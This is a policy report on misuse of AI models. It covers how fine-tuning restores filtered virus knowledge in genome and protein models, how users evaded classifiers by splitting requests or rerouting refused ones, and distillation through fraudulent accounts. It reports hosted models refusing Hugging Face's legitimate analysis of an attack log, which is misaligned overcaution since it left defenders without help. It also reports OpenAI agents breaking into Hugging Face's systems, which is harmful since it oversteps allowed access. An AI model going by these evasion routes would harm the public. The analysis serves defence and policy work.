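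Some models learn from biological sequences instead of human language. A genome model trains on DNA, and a protein model trains on chains of amino acids. Both learn by predicting letters in these sequences, much as a language model predicts words. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new sequences. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are easier to retrain than frontier language models because they are smaller.

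Refusal training is hard to apply here, because a model that continues a DNA sequence doesn't converse with anyone. Developers have filtered the training data instead. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and Nvidia, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out sequences unique to viruses and everything on the Select Agents and Toxins List, a US government list of dangerous pathogens and poisons. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

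Public databases label each sequence by the organism it came from, so this kind of filter is more precise than one for web text. Evo 2's developers could keep bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, in the training data. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, researchers have since used the model to design working bacteriophages, which might help treat infections that resist antibiotics. But Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that limiting these models' knowledge of viruses could slow vaccine design, especially in a pandemic.

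To test how robust the filter is, Black and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that harm humans and, for comparison, a second copy on bacteriophages. They tested whether each model could identify which mutations would help the Covid-19 virus evade antibodies, although that virus was not in any of the models' training data. They scored the models by the probability of ranking a mutation that helps above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The original model and the bacteriophage copy did no better than guessing. The copy trained on harmful viruses scored 0.59, and EVEscape, a tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

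The recovery was real but small. Someone who wanted these predictions would do better to use EVEscape, so the retrained model adds little risk on this task. When Black and colleagues tested the models on 12 other unseen viruses, the two fine-tuned copies did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They had also cut the model's maximum input from a million letters of sequence to about 4,000, which may have hurt its performance. They didn't test whether it could design new viruses.

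In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured how far fine-tuning carries over from one virus to another. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one species in a group of closely related viruses. Within 50 training steps, taking less than an hour on one high-end processor, it could predict the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they held back a whole genus, the next larger group, 1,000 steps reduced the model's error by only about a fifth in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

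Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect human viruses. Fine-tuning the model for 29 hours on one processor, which would cost about $116 at $4 an hour, raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, approaching the score of an unfiltered protein model. Even before fine-tuning, the model's hidden states contained some useful information. By training a simple formula on them, the researchers could predict mutation effects about as well as with an unfiltered model.

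Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2, so neither experiment could measure how much ability filtering had removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained both filtered and unfiltered models. These followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from eight million to three billion parameters. The broadest of the four filters removed every viral protein and its close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

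Separation worked well. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation with measured mutation effects rose by 0.196 on viral proteins, while that of the version trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On other proteins the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. A narrow filter achieved much of this while removing very little data. At 650 million parameters, removing only the human-infecting viruses took out 0.11% of the entries, compared with 4.8% for the broadest filter, but raised the model's error on viral proteins by nearly two-thirds as much.

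However, the effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. At the largest model size, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had worsened mutation predictions for only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by just 0.018. Filtering tended to reduce accuracy most where the unfiltered model had been most accurate, and ESM-2 is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even without filtering. A modest average effect could therefore mean either that the filter missed something or that the model had little predictive ability to begin with.

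The protection was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered ones. For the three-billion-parameter model, this took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. They put the cost at $47 to $79. Training such a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so pretraining on 315 billion tokens used

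6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5,700 exaFLOPs.

Recovery therefore took at most 0.4% of the computing used in the original training. But the cost rose with model size, from about $1 at 150 million parameters to about $15 at 650 million. The larger models also needed more fine-tuning data relative to their original training, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for language models. This could become a real obstacle to recovery in much larger protein models, but Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once, and the trend may not continue.

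An attacker might be able to partly recover the lost ability without the missing sequences. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, closed 63% of its original gap with an unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. Filtering still made a difference, because the unfiltered model moved ahead again when given the same measurements.

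The difficulty with these models is keeping dangerous abilities out after they have been removed. Text on how to enhance a pathogen may be scarce, but most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so attackers can retrain a model on them. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers without stopping them. Retraining has historically taken time and skill, but a coding agent could reduce both.

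Filtering might work better alongside restrictions on data. Maiwald and colleagues found that a filter mostly affected the virus families it removed, and that the models didn't readily learn about one family from others. If a developer left out a family whose sequences were unpublished, the model might therefore lack the ability for longer, as long as they stayed unpublished. This wouldn't help with viruses already in the databases. None of the experiments on these models measured whether anyone could make a dangerous virus, which would still take laboratory work.

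### Cyberattack

Finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Both require reading code closely, predicting how it will handle unexpected input and testing the prediction. Attackers also use some specialised knowledge, such as how malware avoids detection. A filter could remove part of that knowledge, but not the general skill of finding flaws.

Evaluations of GLM-5.2 show how much of this skill is already available in an open-weight model. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 never refused SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The benchmark therefore can't fully compare the two models' hacking ability, but the difference in how often they refuse is clear.

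Government tests measure ability more reliably. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same comparison for narrow cyber tasks. CAISI also says in its full assessment that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

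Most of the skills that testers observed also have lawful uses. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was strong in reverse engineering, cryptographic reasoning and writing custom exploits. The model solved three difficult tasks that also required low-level debugging and changing approach when the first attempt failed. Removing all of these skills would make it a much worse programming assistant.

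Several experiments have nevertheless tried to separate attack from defence. RMU had removed knowledge of basic computer security along with the dangerous material, but *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a cleaner separation. It turned WMDP's cybersecurity texts into questions and answers, then trained a model to do badly on the offensive ones and well on general computing. Performance on the offensive questions fell sharply, with little effect on the others. *ConceptGuard* (2026) uses pairs of requests about the same subject, such as one for a script to steal users' data and one about how to protect it. This tests separation more strictly, because a model that has forgotten the subject will fail both.

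These tests measure how well a model answers questions, and a model that does badly on questions about hacking can still find a flaw in a program it reads. Roland and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation. Their cybersecurity texts were academic papers, while ordinary code stayed in the general training data. Deleting the cybersecurity module could therefore remove what the model learned from the papers and leave it as good at reading code as before. They measured how well the model predicted text but didn't test whether it could break into anything.

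Anthropic tried something closer to the real problem with Claude Opus 4.7, a large commercial model. Its announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, says it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, although it was more capable overall. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports gains in other areas, including a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of working with documents.

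This suggests that a developer can hold back offensive cyber skill while a model improves at programming. But the evidence is weak, because nobody outside Anthropic can compare the model with a version trained without the reduction. Outsiders also can't test whether fine-tuning would bring the ability back, because Opus 4.7 is a hosted model. Anthropic didn't rely on the reduction alone, and released the model with systems that detect and block high-risk cyber requests.

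It is unsettled, even in theory, whether a skill can be removed from a model the way a fact can. A contributor to the discussion in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* argues that skills consist partly of knowledge. Writing Python, for example, requires knowing the language's syntax and standard patterns, which a developer might be able to erase. According to another reply, models may store memorised facts and learned skills in different kinds of internal circuits, so a method that works on one may fail on the other. Even if the first argument is right, erasing the patterns used in hacking would often damage ordinary programming ability, because the two share many of the same patterns.

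Removing knowledge of how attacks work could also make a model less safe for ordinary users, because it might start writing code that is easier to attack. But writing secure code takes different knowledge from exploiting insecure code, so a model might be able to learn good practices without learning the attacks. O'Brien lists separating offensive knowledge from ordinary software engineering among the questions he would like to explore.

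Developers have a commercial reason to keep hacking skill in their models. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a successor trained specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company considered the model so capable that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Defenders want such a model as much as attackers do, so even if a developer found a clean way to remove offensive skill, many customers would prefer a model that still had it.

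### Sexual images of children

A sexual image of a child is harmful in itself, without the offender having to learn or build anything further. Developers can and should keep abuse images out of the training data, but that isn't enough, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. A generator can draw an astronaut riding a horse without having seen a picture of one. Similarly, if it has learned from both ordinary photographs of children and lawful adult pornography, it may be able to produce abuse images without having been trained on any.

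To prevent an image model from generating sexual images of children by filtering its training data, a developer has to remove either images of children or sexual content. Removing images of children would make the model useless for family pictures and illustrated schoolbooks. Removing sexual content limits most users less, though a crude filter will also discard classical paintings and medical illustrations.

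Stability AI removed sexual content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator released in November 2022. Users complained that the new model drew human bodies badly. The filter was so strict that it had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company relaxed it for version 2.1 a few weeks later. People could still use earlier versions, which had been trained with less filtering and were already public.

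Filtering is also less durable here than it may be for biological weapons, because adult images aren't scarce. Producing images of the forbidden combination is a crime in many countries, so researchers have to test harmless combinations instead. Everyday use shows that generators can combine innocent ideas, but it is much less certain how reliably careful filtering would prevent this particular combination, and for how long.

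### Fraud, persuasion and surveillance

Scammers, propagandists and secret police can all use a model for tasks that look like office work, so there is no special body of knowledge to filter out. For example, a fraudulent invoice resembles a real one, and a message from someone posing as a friend has to sound like a real friend wrote it.

*ConceptGuard* includes a pair of requests that shows why the ability to write disinformation is hard to separate from useful abilities. The harmful request is for a fake news story that spreads a conspiracy theory, and the benign one is for advice on recognising such a story. Someone who can explain in detail how false stories persuade people already knows much of what it takes to write one. Novelists, and companies that train staff to spot phishing, also have good reasons to ask for convincing falsehoods.

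The abilities used for surveillance are also hard to separate from useful ones. A government looking for dissidents can have a model read millions of messages and flag the suspicious ones, just as a shop can have it pick out urgent complaints. The model does the same work in both cases and only the instructions differ. Preventing this use by removing the ability would leave the model unable to sort and summarise text, which is one of the main reasons people use language models.

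Developers can more easily leave out specialised functions. They can publish a speech model that can't copy a particular person's voice, or an image model that can't match faces to names. This would protect against some fraud and surveillance, but it would also take voice copying away from people who have lost their speech to illness and use it to speak in their own voices. Other developers will offer these functions separately, so leaving them out of a general model mainly makes abuse less convenient.

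### The threats compared

In the table below, "strong" means an approach would stop most people who attempt the misuse, "partial" means it would stop some or delay them, and "weak" means it would hardly hinder them. The ratings for alignment and removal assume anyone can download the weights. The ratings for access control assume the provider keeps the weights private and no equally capable open-weight model is available. All the ratings are judgements based on evidence of very uneven quality.

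| Threat | Alignment | Removal | Access control | Outside defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Weak: refusals are cheap to strip | Partial: facts are scarce, but the right text restores them | Strong: provider can vet, filter and ban | Partial: suppliers can screen DNA orders, but vaccines take time |
| Chemical weapons | Weak: refusals are cheap to strip | Partial: much of the knowledge is ordinary chemistry | Strong: provider can vet, filter and ban | Partial: states can control ingredients |
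| Virus design with protein and genome models | Weak: no conversation in which to refuse | Weak: public data restore the ability cheaply | Partial: few users to vet, but models are cheap to train | Partial: designs still need laboratory work |
| Explosives advice and encouragement of violence | Partial: works on people who don't seek an altered model | Weak: advice is widely published | Partial: provider can spot warning signs | Partial: shops and police can watch for materials |
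| Cyberattack | Weak: attackers can strip refusals | Weak: the skill is close to programming | Partial: attack and defence requests look alike | Partial: patches work if they arrive in time |
| Sexual images of children | Weak: altered generators are already common | Weak: models combine innocent material | Strong: provider can check every image | Weak: the image itself does harm |
| Fraud and propaganda | Weak: harmful requests can look innocent | Weak: needs only ordinary language | Partial: provider can see patterns across accounts | Partial: services can block links, payments and accounts |
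| Surveillance | Weak: the task looks like office work | Weak: needs only sorting and summarising | Partial: provider can turn customers away | Partial: encryption and law limit what others can read |

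## Whether access control protects, and for how long

The safety gained by hosting a model depends on whether the provider's controls work and how soon people can get the same abilities from a model without such controls.

### One request, step by step

If someone asks a hosted model to help plan experiments that would make an animal virus spread between people, a careful provider has several chances to stop this.

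1. The provider checks the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company doesn't serve countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and that it can make users prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse. Accounts that fail the check lose access.
2. The provider applies the filters for that user's tier. Members of the public get the standard ones, while a scientist whom the provider has vetted may get weaker filters or none.
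3. A classifier, typically a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous subjects, scores the request. If the score is too high, the provider blocks the request before the main model answers.
4. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse it because of its refusal training.
5. If the model starts to answer, a classifier scores the answer too, and the provider can stop it partway.
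6. Slower and more powerful classifiers later go through stored conversations to find attempts that the first ones missed. Anthropic uses a second set of this kind.
7. Investigators link related conversations and accounts, ban the people behind them, warn other companies or the authorities, and use what they learned to improve the classifiers.

The provider can also limit who can use the model by releasing it first to a small group of testers and widening access in stages. All these controls depend on keeping the weights secure. Someone who steals them faces only the model's own refusals, which take little effort to remove.

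Keeping records matters because attackers can try again. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports how OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards. It refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

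1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%.

A ban after the third attempt would reduce this to 1 − 0.915³, or 23%. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Such a ban wouldn't work on a downloaded model, because nobody counts the attempts made on it.

Investigators can also see a purpose that no single request reveals. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its safeguards blocked many requests but not all, because the group had hidden the software's purpose and spread the work over many conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts after an internal investigation. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

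### What the filters cost and what they miss

Anthropic began running classifiers for biological weapons in mid-2025, as a second line of defence in case people got past the model's training. According to Observer, Dario Amodei says that on some models the classifiers make up close to 5% of the total cost of inference, the computing that a provider uses to answer its customers.

Observer also gives Anthropic's projected revenue for 2025 as $4.5 billion and its gross margin as 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue for the cost of providing the service. If all of that had gone on inference, and the 5% had applied to every model for the whole year, the classifiers would have cost

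0.05 × 0.60 × $4.5 billion = $135 million.

The true figure must be lower, because the classifiers ran for only part of the year and the 5% applies only to some models. A large company can afford to run them, but a provider that competes on price, perhaps by running someone else's open-weight model, has an obvious reason not to.

Classifiers also protect only the traffic that a provider sends through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic did not send its contractors' conversations through its classifiers for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The company disclosed this in a risk report in August.

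Anthropic's September report is the most detailed public account so far of what access controls catch. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic withholds the researchers' names and countries and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a virus that causes weeks of severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. They presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days and then changed the platform so that requests Claude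 would refuse went to more permissive models.

In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical.

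The classifiers worked on the subjects Anthropic built them for, but in both cases the researchers continued with a less protected model. A provider's filters can't make a dangerous ability harder to get than it is from the least careful provider with a comparable model.

In the other three cases, the classifiers let the work through. One user had Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system, but someone who wanted to strengthen a virus would need to know about the same genes. The last two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins. Anthropic had built its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, but these molecules were new and could become either painkillers or poisons.

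Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in such technical work, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which sells hosted access, but the cases support it because the suspicious details were mostly about who was asking and how they had obtained access. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A filter strict enough to stop all the worrying efforts would have stopped much of the rest.

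People still sometimes get past all these controls. But Anthropic could discover this research, assess how much Claude had contributed and warn others, and it could do so only because the work ran on its servers.

### Vetted users and locked-out defenders

OpenAI has gone furthest in tying access to identity. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had classed as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

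The public can use Astra, but OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, once it is confident that Astra behaves as intended with the first group.

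Applicants have to show who they are and what they want to do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says they should expect questions about their organisation, its security skills and their planned defensive work, and that approval isn't automatic. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen overall cybersecurity, which may favour large companies over a hospital's two-person IT team. Once approved, users of its coding app can turn on reduced refusals for individual requests.

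Vetting is supposed to give defenders a head start without helping attackers. Hugging Face had to respond without vetted access when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems over a weekend in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack of many thousands of small actions. The company needed to work out quickly, from a log of more than 17,000 events, what the intruders had touched and which passwords and keys they had taken.

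Hugging Face first tried hosted models, but they blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Using that model, the team reconstructed the attack and separated the real damage from decoys in hours instead of days.

A programme like Daybreak could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had joined beforehand, but a company can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face also saw a second benefit in using GLM-5.2, which was that none of the stolen credentials in the log left its own systems. Vetting wouldn't have provided this, because if Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it.

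Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. Open-weight models don't have to match the best hosted ones for this to work. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the log, though it was several months behind the frontier.

### How long the lead lasts

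Hosting a model restricts access to an ability only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that also has it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models generally lag by about four months, which is close to Mozilla's estimate. AISI's general estimate in December 2025, which relied on outside data, was four to eight months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well in cybersecurity as the best hosted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reported that the open-weight models were also much cheaper to run.

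When a company gives defenders a new model before the public, the lag between its public release and an open-weight model catching up can understate how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose vetted defenders get the model in January, the public gets it in March, and an open-weight model catches up in July. The lag counted from public release is four months, but the defenders had six.

What defenders can do with that time depends on how fast they can act. Suppose they use a new hosted model to find a serious flaw in a program that runs on a million machines, and take two months to find it and write a fix. The machines' owners then install the fix gradually. The share of machines still exposed when an equally capable open-weight model appears is

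exposed share = ½^((T − 2) ÷ h)

where T is the defenders' lead in months and h is the number of months in which half of the remaining machines receive the fix. The values of h below are invented, one for software that mostly updates itself and one for equipment that somebody has to update by hand.

| Defenders' lead | Fast updates (h = 1) | Slow updates (h = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |
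| 7 months | 3% | 31% |
| 10 months | 0.4% | 16% |

With fast updates, cutting the lead from ten months to four raises the number of exposed machines from about 4,000 to 250,000. With slow updates, even a ten-month lead leaves nearly 160,000 exposed. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes that defenders find the flaw and that attackers wait for the new open-weight model. Attackers may instead get past a provider's safeguards or study the published fix to identify the flaw.

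OpenAI makes the same point in promoting Daybreak, writing that defenders have a "narrowing window to prepare", as ITPro reports. OpenAI is selling the product it says defenders need, but AISI's measurements support its claim that the time is getting shorter. A lead of a few months is useful for patching browsers, but it would be much less useful against a new virus, because Amodei expects a defence to take years.

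### Theft and distillation

Someone who steals the weights doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Providers can limit which employees can access the weights, encrypt stored copies and restrict how fast data can leave their servers. If a provider would notice any unexplained transfer of more than ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy the model unnoticed. An employee with legitimate access might need much less time.

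The risk of a leak grows with every outsider who receives a copy. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Giving weights to verified users, as Özcan and colleagues propose, runs the same risk. But a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, so a theft doesn't always make the weights public.

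A rival can distill a hosted model by collecting its answers through accounts and training another model on them, without breaking in. The imitation may be worse than the original, and it has none of the provider's safeguards.

The best-known accusation concerns Kimi K3, the open-weight model that started the dispute in Washington. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had secretly used Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to help develop Kimi K3. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that Moonshot had not replied publicly by the following day. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source, because it came out so soon before Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi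 K3*, adds that researchers criticised the lack of evidence.

According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce responded by flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries.

Anthropic published more detail in September, attributing over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. In one ten-day period, it says, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. If this is accurate, Moonshot did train on Claude's outputs. But Anthropic says that most of these requests went to its Opus models, so its account doesn't confirm the White House's claim about Fable or establish how much of Kimi K3's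 ability came from Claude. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's records.

The scale of these campaigns should make them easier to detect. Anthropic says the largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, reached nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate few people would keep up. Even so, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba in about three months, and when it banned one group of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

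Filtering out dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem, because a guarded model's permitted answers can help train an unguarded one. Anthropic found in its experiments that such training can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects.

Stricter access seems to slow distillers down. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the public can't use. It says Z.ai, before releasing GLM-5.3, tried to distil cyber skills from Fable and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. If that is right, the length of the lead depends partly on how well providers guard their models, and is limited by the least guarded of the leading models.

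### Controlling weights after release

Developers can attach a licence to the weights they publish. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, forbids using them for illegal weapons or fraud. A company with lawyers and a reputation will usually comply, but a licence won't deter someone planning a poisoning, and the developer is unlikely to find out in time to sue.

The sites that distribute altered models have more practical power. Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent and any sexual content involving minors, but enforcement has been patchy. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user offering more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nude pictures of prominent political figures. Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after investigations the year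 before, but most of the accounts behind them still appeared to exist.

Hacking tools have followed the same pattern. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November report for Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) writes that Hugging Face took down one model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. The site still hosted thousands of others without safeguards, and in July more than 6,500 were labelled as having had their safety filters removed. George Kurtz, chief executive of CrowdStrike, which had signed the July letter defending open weights, called such models "certainly problematic".

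Better enforcement would make altered models harder to find, which would stop some casual users, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have. A strict ban would also affect security researchers who want a model that won't refuse their requests.

Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, where people can try a model without downloading it. Because Spaces run on the company's servers, it could filter their output as any other provider does. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a study by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, which asked nine of the most popular image-editing models there to undress a woman in a computer-generated picture, and seven did. Only 3% of the Spaces in its audit checked their output in any way.

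AI Forensics also set up a Space that recorded requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests within a week. About 73% were sexual, although nothing marked the Space as suitable for that, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. Whoever runs the servers could refuse these requests today without new research.

A more ambitious idea is to publish weights that run only on locked hardware. The developer would encrypt the weights, so anyone could download the file but nobody could read it without a key. To use the model, a customer would need a processor with a protected area that even its owner can't inspect. The processor would send the developer a signed statement of what software it was running, a step called attestation. If the software included the required filters and had no means of copying or retraining the weights, the developer would send the key, and the processor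 would decrypt the weights inside the protected area.

This would suit a clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own premises. If the keys expired every month, the developer could also withdraw a model it found to be dangerous, which is impossible with ordinary open weights. Some data-centre processors already have protected areas that could serve as a starting point.

But the customer has the machine and as much time as it takes to break into it, and researchers with physical access have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas of this kind. A single successful thief could post the decrypted weights for everyone. The model also wouldn't run on most existing computers, and nobody could study its weights or freely adapt it. Locked weights would therefore give customers the privacy of open weights without most of the other benefits, and would be closer to a hosted model running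 in the customer's building.

### Sensitive knowledge for vetted users only

A provider can combine access control with data filtering. It hosts a model trained on data that excludes dangerous biology and gives that knowledge only to vetted scientists, through a restricted library of papers or a removable module like those AE Studio and Anthropic have tested.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the main model reduces what an attacker can gain. A member of the public who gets past every filter reaches a model that never learned the material, and a thief who copies the main weights gets the same model. The developer could even publish the main weights and keep only the library or module that holds the knowledge on its servers. Because the provider could decide in advance who should have the knowledge, it would also have less need to guess the purpose of each request, which Anthropic found difficult.

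However, a library of papers or a small module is much easier to copy than a whole model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions using papers in the prompt, so someone with a leaked library could use it with the published model straight away.

Vetting also doesn't guarantee good intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. So providers would still have to record what vetted users do, and some of those users will object to a company watching their unpublished research.

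The design works only for knowledge that a developer can hold back, which might include a few thousand papers on enhancing viruses. The design would do little against cyberattacks, which mostly require general programming skill. OpenAI therefore has to control Astra's hacking ability by deciding which customers to trust and which requests to refuse.

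## Whether defences outside the model can carry the rest

How much protection must come from defences outside the model, such as spam filters and software updates, depends on how much the model adds to what attackers could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security to estimate this marginal risk. The method has six steps and assesses one kind of misuse at a time.

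1. Identify the threat. The analyst states who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use a model.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The comparison may be with web search, older software or a hosted model, whose safeguards also sometimes fail.
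5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using models themselves.
6. State the assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only the study of sexual images of children covered all six. They concluded only that the other studies hadn't shown open models making those dangers worse, not that the dangers were imaginary. They also say that the method isn't enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

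### Phishing, step by step

The threat here is a swindler with little technical skill who uses a model to write a personal email to each victim. Swindlers were writing convincing emails long before language models, so the existing risk is considerable. Existing defences include filters in email services and operating systems.

Evidence of marginal risk is where the earlier research falls short. The 2023 study that Kapoor and colleagues examined discussed models writing such emails, but not whether the emails would get past the filters. A rough formula shows why that matters:

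losses = messages sent × share delivered × share of recipients who pay × average payment

Suppose a model lets scammers send twice as many messages and makes each one twice as persuasive. Losses would be four times as high if filters stayed the same, and would stay level if filters cut the share delivered from, say, 4% to 1%. These numbers are invented, but estimating the real change in losses would require data on the number of messages sent, the share delivered and their persuasiveness, which a study that only measures how cheaply a model writes doesn't provide.

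Defenders can adapt fairly easily, because one large email service can improve its filter for all its customers at once. The main assumption is that the message passes through a filter. A phone call in a cloned voice doesn't, so a reassuring result for email wouldn't apply to such calls.

### Biological weapons, step by step

The threat could be a lone attacker or a state programme. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred. Open weights matter more for lone attackers and small groups, since a state can employ its own virologists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and argues that a similar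 group could do far more damage with AI.

The existing risk is a small chance of enormous harm. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, terrorists since 11 September 2001 have managed only crude weapons of this kind, which killed few people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* suggests that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the skill and resources to do it with biology. A model that supplied the skill could change a great deal if a lack of skill is what has prevented such attacks, but it would change less if the main reason is a lack of willing attackers.

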